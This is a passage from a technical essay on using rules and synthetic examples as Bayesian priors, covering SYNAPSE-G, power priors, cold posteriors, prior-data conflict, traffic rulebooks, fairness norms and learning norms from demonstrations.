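Instead of making up for missing observations, a written rule can help to find them. A platform with billions of posts may contain thousands that break a new policy, but nobody has labelled any, and random sampling would turn up almost none. Tavakkol, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SYNAPSE-G*, describe a system that starts from invented examples:

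1. A language model writes examples of the violation.
2. A program links these to similar real posts, and similar real posts to one another.
3. Labels spread along the links, so that posts close to known violations get high scores.
4. A person or a language model checks the posts with the highest scores, and the results become new starting points.

The checked posts then become training data for a classifier. Because the invented examples only guide the search, the classifier can learn from real violations, and a clumsy invented example does less harm than it would in a knowledge dataset.

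Tavakkol and colleagues tested the search on 39,565 social media comments, of which 2,598 (6.6%) were positive. It started from 19 comments that a language model had written for an earlier study. The system had found 28.6% of the positives after checking 2.4% of the comments, and 40.8% after checking 5%. So about 78% of the first 950 comments it selected were positive, twelve times the rate in a random sample. About 31% of the next thousand or so were positive.

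The comparison method, a logistic regression retrained after each round, also started with 19 known negatives. It had to score 8,000 comments per round to find a similar share, and with no limit on scoring it found more than SYNAPSE-G. SYNAPSE-G therefore reduces computation at large scale but does not search better in every setting.

The starting examples need to be correct and varied. In a simplified model of the search, Tavakkol and colleagues prove that the expected share of violations found rises with the proportion of starting examples that are real violations, and with the number of different posts the examples connect to. But when most of the examples are correct, greater variety lowers the share of checked posts that are violations, because fewer posts are close to two examples at once.

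The published test doesn't show how well this works from a written policy, because a comment counted as positive if any annotator had marked it as targeting transgender people, whether or not it broke a rule. Tavakkol and colleagues report that Google has used the system with examples generated for a large number of abuse policies, many of which had little or no labelled data, but they give no figures. The method also doesn't measure how common violations are. The first 950 comments were not a representative sample, since 78% of them were positive, compared with 6.6% overall.

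Examples generated from existing data are a weaker source of knowledge. In *Synthetic Data Alone is Enough?*, Feng, Long and colleagues (2026) trained six networks to recognise 103 rare genetic conditions from children's faces, using only images that a generator had produced from a few real photographs. With the best number of generated images for each network, three of the six did better than the same network trained on the real photographs, and three did worse. Feng and colleagues chose that number using the test images, so these results somewhat overstate the networks' performance. All six networks got worse when the number of generated images rose from about 8,000 to 10,000, which Feng and colleagues attribute to repetitive or poor images.

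### A test of rarity itself

The driving studies made data scarce by discarding observations at random, which reduces every kind of scene in the same proportion. The test set still consists mainly of ordinary driving, so a kind of scene that makes up one in a thousand test cases has almost no effect on the average. If the rule improved the negative log-likelihood by 3 in those scenes, making the correct path twenty times as probable, the average would improve by 0.003, too little to appear in results reported to two decimals.

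Manas and colleagues cite near-accidents as a reason for using rules, but they report no separate score for near-accidents. They also claim that their network does particularly well at intersections, based on a few pictured scenes. They say the rules about stopping apply to only part of the test set, yet they average the scores for those rules over all of it.

A direct test could take a situation that is common in the recordings and make it rare only in training. Junctions with stop signs would be suitable, because a program can find them on the map without looking at what the driver did. The researchers would train the network on all the other training scenes plus 0, 5, 20 or 100 stop-sign scenes, and put the remaining stop-sign scenes in the test set. They would then have enough cases to measure performance in a situation the network had hardly seen, and could repeat the test with different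 samples of stop-sign scenes in training.

The researchers would train two networks on these observations, one with the rule as its prior and one without. Both networks should first be trained on the same pictures, but with labels unrelated to stopping for the second, so that extra pictures can't explain any difference in results. The researchers would score predictions for drivers who stopped separately from predictions for those who didn't. If the arithmetic above carries over to networks, the rule should improve predictions for the first group and worsen them for the second. Predictions for the second group should worsen less in a third network, whose labels reflect how often drivers fail to stop at different kinds of junction.

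The same design could measure how much common scenes weaken the rule's effect on predictions. The researchers would keep twenty stop-sign scenes and increase the number of other scenes from a thousand to thirty thousand. In a table with a separate rate for each type of scene, this would not change the predictions at stop signs, so any drift away from the rule in the learned model would come from its shared weights.

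## How strongly the prior should bind, and what happens when it is wrong

The doctor in the earlier example, who expects 10% of patients to respond to a placebo, has a prior of Beta(1, 9), worth ten imaginary patients. If someone enters those ten patients in the dataset twice, the prior becomes Beta(2, 18), even though the doctor has learned nothing new. With a hundred copies it becomes Beta(100, 900), which a trial of 300 real patients can hardly move.

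### Twice the labels, twice the weight

A labelled rule has the same problem. Copying every label in the knowledge dataset squares its likelihood, so the prior becomes

$$\pi_K(\theta) \propto p(D_K \mid \theta)^2\,\pi_0(\theta),$$

and the precision that the labels give each weight doubles. In the earlier one-weight example, the rule favours 2.0 with a precision of 100 and the observations favour 1.0 with a precision of 25. One copy of the labels gives 1.80, two give 1.89 and ten give 1.98.

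The error is treating the copies as independent observations. Given the first copy, the second has probability 1 for every θ, so it should leave the posterior unchanged. Dale and colleagues allow for this because an analyst's prior can treat real and synthetic data differently, according to what she knows about how each arose.

Sometimes the knowledge determines how many observations to invent. In an example from Dale and colleagues, an analyst knows that a faulty recorder drops every second head from a series of coin flips. If it recorded 25 heads and 50 tails, she can add the 25 missing heads and no more. A speed limit doesn't determine how many observations to add. The builders of a traffic predictor also can't label just a handful of scenes, because the network needs thousands to learn what the rule means on different roads.

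Schlauch and colleagues wrote in 2022 that, in theory, the knowledge dataset need not be similar in size to the observational dataset, because the method implicitly trades off the two. That holds only if someone sets the prior's strength separately from the number of labels.

### Power priors

Medical statisticians met this problem when they wanted to reuse old trials whose patients might differ from the new ones. The power prior, which Ibrahim and Chen introduced in 2000, raises the likelihood of the historical data D₀ to an exponent a₀ between 0 and 1:

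$$p(\theta \mid D_0, a_0) \propto p(D_0 \mid \theta)^{a_0}\,\pi_0(\theta).$$

An exponent of 0 on the likelihood of the old data discards those data, and an exponent of 1 counts them in full. *BayesPPDSurv* (2024) describes how each of several old datasets can have its own exponent. If a dataset contains every label ten times, an exponent of 0.1 exactly cancels the duplication.

One way to choose the exponent is to ask how far the old rate may lie from the new one. According to *ANPP* (2024), Chen and Ibrahim linked the two questions in 2006 through a hierarchical model, which lets the true value vary between studies. A simple version is easy to derive. Suppose m old patients had a response rate near p, and the new rate differs from the old by a random amount with standard deviation δ. The old estimate then misses the new rate with variance p(1 − p)/m + δ², and the exponent that gives the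 power prior this variance is

$$a_0 = \frac{1}{1 + m\,\delta^2 / \big(p(1-p)\big)}.$$

The effective prior sample size, a₀m, cannot exceed p(1 − p)/δ². For a rate near 10% and a typical difference of 5 percentage points, the limit is 36. A hundred old patients then count as 26, a thousand as 35 and a million as 36. This suits a labelling program because extra labels lower the exponent a₀ and leave the total weight almost unchanged.

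Other analysts treat the exponent as unknown and estimate it along with θ. In the first version, multiplying the historical likelihood by an arbitrary constant changed the answer. *Normalized Power Prior Bayesian Analysis* (2022) studies a normalized version that fixes this, and argues that the estimated exponent is a good measure of how much the old and new data disagree.

However, *ANPP* cites a proof that the estimate converges to zero if the two datasets differ at all. *Optimal Priors for the Discounting Parameter of the Normalized Power Prior* (2023) cites simulations in which large datasets led to more discounting than the analysts wanted. Agreement between datasets hardly raises the exponent. *Normalized power priors always discount historical data* (2022) considers two studies with almost the same result, log risk ratios of 0.15 and 0.16, each with a standard error of 0.06. If every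 exponent is equally probable at first, the average exponent starts at 0.50. The formula gives 0.58 after both studies, and unlimited agreeing data could raise it only to 0.60.

A rule with exceptions never fits the observations exactly, so given enough traffic data, an estimated exponent would approach zero and remove the rule everywhere, including at the level crossing with only twenty recordings. An exponent based on a stated δ avoids this problem, but someone has to justify the value of δ.

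### How published systems set the strength

In a network, the coefficient on the quadratic penalty or on the KL divergence plays the same role as the exponent, and it can also exceed one. Schlauch and colleagues suggested in 2022 that builders who want a rule to bind more strongly can artificially sharpen the prior. In the Gaussian approximation, doubling the prior's precision has the same effect as labelling every scene twice. Builders may have good reasons to do this, for example because off-road predictions are especially harmful, but the sharpened prior then reflects their preferences as well as their beliefs.

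The coefficient's meaning also depends on whether the software sums or averages the training loss. Bayes' rule pairs the full penalty with a loss summed over all N observations. Training code often averages the loss instead, and the penalty must then be divided by N as well, or the prior will be N times too strong.

In their 2024 study, Schlauch and colleagues set both penalty coefficients "ad-hoc" to the inverse of the effective dataset size, to avoid tuning them. If their loss is an average, this is Bayes' rule with every label from the knowledge task counted in full. If it is a sum, the prior has about 1/32,000 of its Bayesian strength when they train on all of NuScenes. An average is more plausible, since the encoded rule clearly affected the results.

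In the 2022 variational network, the KL coefficient was one over the batch size, the number of scenes processed at each training step. A search over batch sizes from 4 to 16 picked 12, so the coefficient could have been anywhere from 0.06 to 0.25 for reasons unrelated to how much anyone trusts the rule.

Sam and colleagues chose their settings on validation data. They searched between 0.0001 and 0.1 for the factor that scales the KL divergence, and between 10⁻¹¹ and 10⁻⁶ for a second factor, the "prior weight". On the hospital records, the largest prior weight they tried was 10⁻⁶. With 2,000 labelled hours and an averaged loss, the weight under Bayes' rule would be 1/2,000, which is 500 times as large. If the factor multiplies the prior during training on the labels, as its name suggests, the prior may have been too weak to have much effect. This may help explain why the clinical rule was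 barely detectable in the trained networks, although the labels may also have outweighed it.

### Cold posteriors

One argument for changing the strength of a prior comes from networks that know no rules at all. In *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?* (2020), Wenzel and colleagues found that networks predicted better when they raised the whole posterior to a power greater than one:

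$$p_T(\theta \mid D) \propto \big[\,p(D \mid \theta)\,p(\theta)\,\big]^{1/T}, \qquad T < 1.$$

A posterior raised to the power 1/T, with T below 1, is called a cold posterior because physicists use the same formula with T as a temperature. If the model and the prior were right, T = 1 should be best.

Lowering T in this way sharpens the prior and the likelihood by the same factor, so it gives a rule no more weight relative to the observations. At T = 0.1, the precisions in the one-weight example rise from 100 and 25 to 1,000 and 250. The peak stays at 1.8, while the standard deviation shrinks from 0.089 to 0.028. The balance changes only when someone tempers the prior or the likelihood alone.

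Researchers have proposed several causes for the effect, including a poor prior. Aitchison (2020) pointed to the way people assemble benchmarks. If they keep only images on which several annotators agree, each label stands for several judgements and deserves more weight than one. Izmailov and colleagues (2021) used enormous amounts of computation to sample the posterior more accurately. They found little need for cooling and traced most of the effect to data augmentation (training on shifted or mirrored copies of the same images). Kapoor and colleagues (2022) argued that the usual likelihood for classification assumes more label noise than benchmarks contain. Each cause probably accounts for some cases, and researchers have not settled on a single recommended temperature.

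Aitchison's explanation and the one from data augmentation both depend on how many observations an image should count as, which is also the issue in the duplicate-label problem. A better score at a low temperature can therefore be a sign that observations are miscounted in training, so it is weak evidence that a traffic rule deserves more weight.

### Why validation data cannot settle the strength for rare cases

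Tuning the prior's strength on validation data works well when new cases resemble the validation set and the goal is good average performance, but it works badly for the rare situations where the prior has the most influence.

The NuScenes validation set has 8,560 observations, so a situation that occurs in one scene in a thousand appears about nine times. Suppose that a stronger prior lowers the negative log-likelihood by 0.5 in each of those nine scenes, making the correct path 65% more probable, and raises it by 0.001 in every other scene. The gains total 4.5 and the losses 8.6, so validation favors the weaker prior, even though the loss in each common scene is too small to notice.

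Scoring the nine rare scenes separately is also unreliable, because there are so few of them. If 10% of drivers break the rule in that situation, there is a 39% chance that none of the nine did. The strongest prior tested will then usually look best, whatever the true rate is. If two of the nine broke it, the observed rate is 22%, and tuning will favour a prior that is too weak.

### A placebo rate that is wrong by a factor of 2.5

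Suppose the doctor believes that 10% of patients respond to a placebo, but the true rate is 25%. The table shows her estimate if the trial matches the true rate, with 5 responders among 20 patients or 75 among 300.

| Prior | Imaginary patients | Estimate with 20 real patients | Estimate with 300 real patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 1), which treats all rates as equally probable | 2 | 27.3% | 25.2% |
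| Beta(1, 9) | 10 | 20.0% | 24.5% |
| Beta(10, 90) | 100 | 12.5% | 21.3% |
| Beta(100, 900) | 1,000 | 10.3% | 13.5% |

The last three rows express the same belief with different amounts of confidence. The doctor's own prior puts her estimate off by five percentage points with 20 patients and half a point with 300. The same prior counted a hundred times would leave her estimate far from the truth even after the larger trial.

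Because results from real trials vary around the true rate, a weak prior can reduce error in a small trial even when it is mistaken. With 20 patients, the typical error (the root mean square over many trials) is 9.7 percentage points for the raw response rate and 8.2 with the Beta(1, 9) prior, because pulling the estimate towards 10% removes more random variation than it adds bias. The stronger Beta(10, 90) prior raises the error to 12.6 points. With 300 patients, the error is about 2.5 points for both the raw rate and Beta(1, 9), and 4.2 for Beta(10, 90).

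For a prior mean that is wrong by δ, the number of imaginary patients that minimises the typical error is

$$k = \frac{p(1-p)}{\delta^2},$$

whatever the number of real patients. This is the same ratio that limits the power prior. Here p is 0.25 and δ is 0.15, so the best k is 8.3, close to the doctor's ten. The prior does more harm than good above about 29 imaginary patients if the trial has 20 real ones, and above about 17 if it has 300.

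A prior that reduces the typical error may still not be worth using if its bias favours one conclusion. Underestimating the placebo response makes a drug look better than it is. If 35% of patients respond to the drug, its true advantage is 10 points, but the doctor's estimate from 20 placebo patients would, on average, put it at 15.

### Detecting a conflict

Nobody knows δ in a real trial, but the observations can sometimes reveal that it is large. A test for prior-data conflict computes the probability, under the prior, of results at least as extreme as those observed. George Box proposed checks of this kind in 1980, and Evans and Moshonov developed them for prior-data conflict in 2006.

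With the Beta(1, 9) prior, the probability of five or more responders among 20 patients is 13%, and the probability of 75 or more among 300 is 8%. Neither result clearly conflicts with the prior, because Beta(1, 9) is broad enough to give rates above 25% a probability of 7.5%. Yet the larger trial leaves little doubt that the rate is well above 10%. With Beta(10, 90), these probabilities are 6% and about 0.03%, so only the larger trial shows a clear conflict. The test detects priors that are both wrong and narrow, but only once there are enough data to outweigh much of the prior anyway.

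For networks, Manas and colleagues concede that their method doesn't guarantee that the rules are informative about how drivers behave. They suggest that a measure of alignment between priors and observations would help people choose rules. Builders can get a crude measure with almost no extra work by having the labelling program check the path nearest to each real driver's path, then counting violations separately for each kind of situation. Violations in 40% of a thousand scenes show that the rule is a poor guide in that situation, but twenty scenes are too few to judge a rule by, even if none contains a violation.

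### Falling back on a vague prior

Instead of testing a prior and then deciding what to do, an analyst can include the possibility of error in the prior itself. A robust mixture prior gives a probability w to the informative prior and 1 − w to a vague one. Schmidli and colleagues proposed priors of this kind in 2014 for trials that reuse historical control groups. Bayes' rule updates w according to how well each component predicted the data:

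$$w' = \frac{w\,m_I}{w\,m_I + (1-w)\,m_V},$$

where m_I is the probability of the observed data under the informative prior and m_V is their probability under the vague one.

Suppose the analyst gives a probability of 80% to Beta(10, 90) and 20% to Beta(1, 1). If 75 of 300 patients respond, the weight of the informative prior drops to 7% and the estimate is 24.9%, compared with 21.3% under Beta(10, 90) alone. If 2 of 20 respond, as the doctor expects, the informative prior's weight rises to 96%. But if 5 of 20 respond, its weight falls only to 77%, and the estimate is 16.0%. This is better than the 12.5% under Beta(10, 90) alone, but still far from the observed rate of 25%.

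The mixture is harder to use with a network because m_I and m_V are averages over all settings of the network's weights, which makes them as intractable as the posterior. A single w for the whole dataset would also depend mainly on common scenes. RuleFuser, a planner, avoids this by adjusting the weight of its rules to the evidence in each scene, but it responds to a lack of data and does not detect wrong rules. Sam and colleagues also tried a mixture of up to five Gaussians, and average accuracy on the digits with misleading backgrounds rose with each Gaussian they added. But every component encodes the same rule, so their mixture has no fallback if that rule is wrong.

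### Sweeping the strength

The simplest check is to fit the model at several prior strengths and see which conclusions change. With 300 patients in the placebo table, the estimate changes by less than one percentage point when the prior is worth 10 imaginary patients instead of 2, so the choice between them hardly matters. With 20 patients it changes by seven points, and anyone reporting the result should mention that.

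Published sweeps of prior strength in neural networks are rare. Manas and colleagues varied the posterior temperature from 5 to 45 and found the best results between 15 and 30. The negative log-likelihood hardly changed across the full range, but the error of the most probable path grew outside 15 to 30. They describe the temperature as the setting that balances traffic rules against data. Elsewhere in the paper, however, a temperature recalibrates the network's uncertainty at test time, and a separate coefficient scales the prior. It is therefore unclear how much we can learn from the sweep about how strongly the rules should bind.

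### Correcting an unreliable source with labelled data

All these methods reduce the weight of a doubtful source. Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, measures the source's error and subtracts it. Polson and Sokolov present it as a non-Bayesian relative of priors made from imaginary observations. It needs a model's predictions for a large unlabelled sample and for a small labelled one. The estimate of an average is then

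$$\hat\theta = \hat\theta^{\,\text{pred}}_{\text{unlabelled}} + \big(\hat\theta^{\,\text{true}}_{\text{labelled}} - \hat\theta^{\,\text{pred}}_{\text{labelled}}\big).$$

Suppose a roadside camera system flags 6% of 100,000 cars as speeding. Police check 500 other cars from the same road with accurate equipment. The system flags 5% of those, but 12% are really speeding, so the estimate for the road is 6 + (12 − 5) = 13%. If every flagged car among the 500 was speeding, the standard error is 1.1 percentage points, compared with 1.5 for the 500 checked cars alone. This is about as precise as checking 800 cars without the camera system. A worse system would widen the interval but would not bias the estimate. A later version, PPI++, weights the predictions to minimize the variance.

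The method doesn't improve the estimate if the rule makes the same prediction for everyone. If the system predicts that all drivers obey the limit, it flags 0% of both samples, the correction is 12%, and the estimate is what the police would have reported without it. The labelled cases must also represent the population of interest, and there must be enough of them to measure the error. Polson and Sokolov point out that an expert's imaginary observations can describe conditions that the data don't cover, such as a launch at 31°F, which prediction-powered inference cannot do. Prediction-powered inference suits common events for which there is a biased but informative source of predictions. Of the two, only a prior can be used where there are no labelled cases, but then no data will correct it if it is wrong.

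### Choosing and reporting a strength

For a network that learns a rule from labels, a workable procedure is as follows:

1. Before training, write down how far the rule's predictions could plausibly be from the real rates in each kind of situation. Use p(1 − p)/δ² to turn this into a number of observations.
2. Measure the strength that the network actually has. Add invented observations that contradict the rule in one kind of situation until the prediction has moved halfway towards them. The number this takes is roughly the effective prior sample size there. Adjust the coefficient until it matches the number from the first step.
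3. Label every scene twice and retrain. If the predictions change noticeably, the strength still depends on the number of labels.
4. Refit with no prior, and with a tenth and ten times the chosen strength. Score rare situations separately from common ones, and people who broke the rule separately from those who followed it.
5. Publish the number of labels, the coefficient, whether the loss is a sum or an average, and how the value was chosen, along with every prediction that changed materially between the strengths in step 4.

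## Social norms and regulations as priors

If drivers break a traffic rule more often than a prior predicts, Bayesian updating lowers the estimate of how many comply. This is the right correction for a model that predicts traffic. But the rule also sets out what drivers ought to do, and speeding doesn't become permissible because it is common. The updated estimate describes only what drivers do, so a model that uses it to choose its own actions will copy their violations.

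### Ten thousand drivers against a rule

Suppose a traffic engineer expects 95% of drivers to comply with some rule and is as confident as if she had watched 200 of them. Her prior is Beta(190, 10). She then records 10,000 drivers, of whom 60% comply, and the posterior mean is

$$\frac{190 + 6{,}000}{200 + 10{,}000} = 60.7\%.$$

The prior now has 2% of the weight. A car needs this number to guess whether the driver on a side road will give way. If it still expected 95% of drivers to comply, it would rely on many who don't.

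The same number is a bad basis for choosing the car's own actions. A car that sampled its actions from the prediction would break the rule 39% of the time. A car that always took the most probable action would comply every time, since 60.7% is a majority, but it would break the rule every time if compliance on that road fell to 49%.

A stronger prior doesn't solve the problem. To hold the estimate at 90%, the engineer would need a prior with as much weight as 60,000 observed drivers. If she eventually recorded 100,000 drivers with the same compliance rate, the prior would need as much weight as 600,000. Such a strong prior would also make the model badly overestimate how many other drivers comply.

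RuleFuser relies least on its traffic rules where it has the most recordings of human driving, so it is mildly prone to learning drivers' violations of those rules. If most drivers in the recordings rolled through stop signs, adding more such recordings would move the planner towards rolling through them too.

For some norms, how people behave is evidence of what one ought to do. Which side of an escalator to stand on is a convention whose purpose is for everyone to do the same, so if 90% of people in an unfamiliar city stand on the left, a visitor should too. A speed limit is different because it protects pedestrians whether or not other drivers obey it. Someone has to decide which kind of norm a rule is before letting observations revise it, because the observations don't show which kind it is.

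### Separating beliefs from objectives

A car can use the estimate of 60.7% without imitating it if its designers keep predictions and objectives apart. In a scene x, the car chooses the action

$$a^* = \arg\min_{a \in A(x)} \Big\{ \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p(y \mid x, a)}\big[C(a, y)\big] + \lambda V(a) \Big\}.$$

Here y is what the other road users do, and C is the resulting harm or delay. V measures how badly the car's own action breaks the rules, and λ is the weight of the penalty for a violation. A(x) is the set of actions the designers permit. The prior on compliance is used only in the prediction p(y | x, a). Recordings of other drivers do not change V, λ or A(x).

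Suppose the car approaches a side road from which another driver should give way. Keeping its speed incurs a loss of 10 units if the other driver pulls out, and slowing down incurs a loss of 1 unit either way. If compliance is 95%, the expected loss from keeping its speed is 0.5, so the car carries on. If compliance is 60.7%, the expected loss is 3.9, so the car slows down. Learning that other drivers break the rule makes this car more careful, whereas a car that imitated them would break the rule more often.

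A rule can enter the formula in two places. One is A(x), where removing an action imposes a hard limit. A hard limit suits rules that a program can check when the car chooses an action, that always leave the car something legal to do, and that have no exceptions the designers want to allow. A cap on the car's own speed nearly meets these conditions, because a car can almost always go slower. The limit applies only to the actions the car chooses, so the car's predictions of other drivers can still include speeding.

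A rule with exceptions belongs in the second term as a separate objective. If a broken-down van blocks the lane beside a solid white line, a hard limit on crossing the line keeps the car waiting until someone tows the van. If the penalty for crossing equals that for a minute's delay, the car waits up to a minute and then passes when the oncoming lane is clear. But with any finite penalty, a large enough benefit justifies a violation. That is acceptable for a white line but not for hitting a pedestrian, so designers also need a way to state which rules matter more.

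### Fourteen rules in order of priority

In 2019, Censi and colleagues proposed the rulebook, a list of rules with priorities between them. Each rule has a score for how badly a given drive violates it. To compare two drives, a program finds the most important rule that each one breaks. The drive whose rule is less important ranks higher. If that rule is the same for both, the drive with the smaller violation ranks higher. If the rulebook doesn't rank the two rules against each other, the program can't rank the drives.

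Helou, Dusi and colleagues (2021), in *The Reasonable Crowd*, tested a rulebook of this kind against human judgement. Experts at the self-driving company Motional wrote 14 rules. The highest priority was avoiding collisions with pedestrians and other vulnerable road users, followed by avoiding collisions with vehicles and then staying in the drivable area. Keeping to the speed limit and staying in lane ranked near the bottom. The team simulated 576 drives through 92 traffic scenarios. Sixty-five annotators watched videos of 1,682 pairs of drives, each pair through the same scenario, and picked the more reasonable drive in each.

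Almost every drive involved a trade-off between rules. The average drive broke four rules, and only about 4% broke none, partly because the team had selected scenarios in which rules conflict. The rulebook produced no preference for 118 pairs. For the remaining pairs, its preference matched the crowd's overall preference 78.9% of the time. The median annotator matched the crowd's preference on 84.1% of pairs, and a random forest, the best of the models trained on the annotations, matched it on 82.3%.

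Some, but not all, of the rulebook's errors reflect disagreement among people. Helou and colleagues added a small decision tree to settle the pairs that the rulebook left undecided. The combination agreed with the majority of annotators on 87% of the pairs where they were nearly unanimous and on 57% of those where they were almost evenly split.

One of the conflicts comes from the rulebook's strict priority order. In one drive, the car passed far too close to a vehicle on its right. In the other, it strayed slightly onto the wrong side of the road. All 14 annotators preferred the second drive, but the rulebook ranked the first higher because driving on the correct side has priority over keeping clear of vehicles on the right. Helou and colleagues suggest ignoring a breach of the more important rule if it falls below a threshold learned from data.

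Weighing all violations against each other, as logistic regression does, would allow for small breaches, but it can also rate hitting a pedestrian as better than hitting another vehicle, which is a worse failure. In a pair with those two outcomes, 29 of 34 annotators preferred the collision with the vehicle, and the rulebook also ranked it as better. Logistic regression and the random forest, trained on the same annotations, ranked the collision with the pedestrian as better. Unlike learned weights, a strict order rules this out by construction.

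Priorities also affect how someone should write a knowledge dataset. Labels of 1 and 0 for each rule can teach a network what every rule forbids, but not which rule to break when it can't satisfy them all. A program could instead use the rulebook to compare two candidate paths and train the network to score the better one higher:

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(f_{\text{better}} - f_{\text{worse}}\big).$$

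Another advantage over yes-or-no labels is that this loss depends only on differences between scores, as the softmax probabilities of the observation task do. The knowledge task would therefore no longer fix the overall level of the scores, which has no effect on the predicted path. Because the scores are finite, the resulting prior would still enforce the order only softly.

Ordering the rules by hand gets harder as their number grows. Fourteen rules make 91 pairs, and with three possible relations for each pair there are up to 3⁹¹ rulebooks, a number with 44 digits. The test covered only two small maps in sunny weather, with no traffic lights, stop signs or bicycles. Adding any of these requires new rules that must also be placed in the order.

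### Different countries and disputed norms

Drivers behave differently in different places, partly because of local norms and regulations. Schlauch and colleagues therefore suggested in 2022 that informed priors could adapt a model to another country. This would only require labeling the scenes according to the local rules and repeating the knowledge task.

A prior based on labels for each country's traffic rules can distinguish countries whose rules differ, such as on which side of the road to drive, but not countries with the same rules and different habits. Suppose two countries both require drivers to stop for pedestrians at crossings, but 90% of drivers stop in one and 50% in the other. The labels are identical, so the prior is too. A model that predicts what drivers will do needs local counts of how often they stop, while a self-driving car should stop in both countries.

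Habits also affect what counts as considerate driving. *Social Impact Regularization in IQ-Learn* (Koev, 2026), a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, cites research documenting cultural differences in violation rates, yielding and attitudes to assertive manoeuvres. A gap that is normal on a shared urban street may be dangerously aggressive on a motorway. Koev concludes that one fixed setting can't suit every place. The same limitation applies to a prior learned from one set of labels.

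People in the same country can agree that a model should be fair but disagree about what fairness means. The fairness score from Sam and colleagues' experiments penalises a network that makes positive predictions more often for one group than for another. Suppose 50 people in one group of 100 have jobs and 40 in another group of 100 do. A network that classifies all 200 people correctly predicts jobs for 50% of the first group and 40% of the second, so the score penalises it. To avoid any penalty, the network has to misclassify at least ten people. If fairness instead means equal error rates, the fully accurate network is fair. Employment records can't determine which definition is right, so whoever writes the score has to choose one.

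A fairness norm encoded as a prior also loses influence as labelled data accumulate, so it would affect the network less after 100,000 labels than after 1,000. That makes sense if the norm is a guess about the world that data can improve, but a commitment to treating groups equally should not weaken because the dataset has grown. A fairness penalty added to the average training loss with a fixed coefficient keeps the same relative weight as the number of labels grows. Requiring the finished model to satisfy a fairness limit goes further, because the limit can't be traded for accuracy.

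### The knowledge task as a compliance test

Schlauch and colleagues also proposed using the knowledge dataset to test finished models. A model's performance on the knowledge task could help show whether it complies with certain regulations or exhibits certain norms or biases. They expect that certifying autonomous driving systems may come to require this kind of validation. The idea is attractive because the labels already exist and regulators could write their own.

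Once the model has trained on observations, its scores may no longer reliably indicate whether a path is legal. Observations don't determine the overall level of the scores, so two models that make exactly the same predictions can classify the same path differently, one as legal and the other as illegal.

An examiner can avoid this by adding up the probability that the model gives to illegal paths. But a lower total isn't always better for a model that predicts other drivers. At the junction with confusing signs, 10% of drivers enter a one-way street in the wrong direction. A predictor that gives such paths no probability gets the best possible score but leaves the car unprepared for those drivers. The examiner should instead compare the predicted share of violations with the observed share.

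A separate planner chooses the car's actions, so even a perfect result for the predictor is little evidence of how the car drives. To certify the car, the examiner has to test the planner on many scenes. By the rule of three, she needs about 30,000 scenes without a violation to show with 95% confidence that the planner breaks a rule in fewer than one scene in 10,000.

If the same program labels the training scenes and the test scenes, the test measures agreement with the program. For example, a program that treats cars as having no width will label driving with one wheel on the pavement as legal. An independent test would use a separate labelling program written from the text of the law, and the two programs are likely to disagree wherever the law is vague.

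### Inferring a norm from what people do

Many norms aren't written down, so researchers have tried to infer them from behaviour. To do so, they have to assume some link between what people do and what they think they ought to do. A common assumption is that people pursue their own interests unless a norm stops them. Behaviour that goes against people's own interests is then evidence of a norm.

Inferring a norm from behaviour depends heavily on what people would do without it. Suppose 60 of 100 drivers keep to 30 mph on an unmarked road, and an observer assumes 95% would do so if a limit were in force. If she thinks only 10% would drive that slowly without a limit, the data favour a limit by about 280 million to one. If she thinks 20% would, the data favour the absence of a limit by about 36 million to one. She ends up almost certain in both cases, although the behaviour is the same.

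The usual technique is inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the rewards that would explain someone's actions. In *Learning Behavioral Soft Constraints from Demonstrations*, Glazier, Loreggia and colleagues (2022) start with the reward R that a person would pursue without constraints. They then look for the penalties P that make the demonstrated paths most probable, assuming that people choose a path τ with a probability proportional to exp(R(τ) − P(τ)), adjusted for chance events along the way. The learned constraints are soft because the penalties are finite. The method can transfer these constraints to a new environment, since they attach to features such as the colour of a square.

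Their tests use small grids in which each move subtracts 4 points, reaching the goal adds 10 and breaking a constraint subtracts 50. One action in ten fails and produces a random move. According to the supplement to a companion paper, *Making Human-Like Trade-offs in Constrained Environments by Learning from Demonstrations* (2021), the method recovers soft constraints accurately even from few demonstrations. But a violation loses as many points as 12.5 moves, so demonstrators will almost always go around a forbidden square if the detour adds fewer moves than that. Their paths would look almost the same if the penalty were 5,000 points. To learn how soft a constraint is, a method needs demonstrations from situations where obeying it loses many points.

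*DRIVE* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) moves from grids to real traffic filmed by drones. It learns a cost for every small change in a car's position and speed, which is low for changes that human drivers often make. A planner then looks for a fast route whose steps all cost less than 0.05. Geng and colleagues report that the planner violated the learned soft constraint 0.0% of the time. But a violation is a step that costs more than 0.05, which the planner's own rules exclude, so this result confirms that the planner enforces its constraint. A separate test would be needed to show whether the constraint matches any norm that drivers hold, for example a comparison with human judgements like those that Helou and colleagues collected.

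A learned cost is also hard to inspect. *Symplex* (Deane and Ray, 2025) instead learns norms as short logical rules that a person can read and correct. In a simulated town, the system learned to stay on the road and to enter junctions only on green. After further demonstrations in which drivers left the road to get round a pothole, it learned a new rule about potholes with a larger penalty than the rule about staying on the road. The car then left the road to avoid the pothole and returned to the road afterwards. A version with hard constraints got stuck. This is a single test without error rates, but it shows how later demonstrations can add an exception without erasing the rule.

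### Mistaking habits for norms

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, use Bayes' rule to infer which norms a group follows. In their simulation, agents eat apples, which grow back more slowly as a nearby river gets dirtier. Three experienced agents follow five norms, one of which obliges cleaners to clean the river once it is more than 30% dirty. A newcomer assigns a low prior probability to each of 68 possible norms. After every action by the others, it calculates how probable that action would be with and without each norm, and updates the norm's probability accordingly.

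The newcomer learned within 300 steps, while earlier methods that learn habits by trial and error needed millions. By then it had accepted 83% of the real norms, but only 32% of the norms it accepted were real. These averages work out to roughly 13 accepted norms, of which four were real.

Some of the false norms came from regularities that had another cause. For instance, newcomers concluded that nobody may move while the river is more than 55% dirty. Regular cleaning meant that the river hardly ever got that dirty, so they had never seen anyone move in those conditions. Others were almost the same as a real norm but had a different threshold. The method updates each norm separately, so when one norm explains the evidence, similar norms don't become less likely.

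The newcomers also made the opposite mistake, taking a norm that was hard to obey for one that didn't exist. Farmers had a duty to pay their cleaner in apples, but they had to chase the cleaner to do it and often failed. After 300 steps, the newcomers' average confidence that the duty existed was only 0.4.

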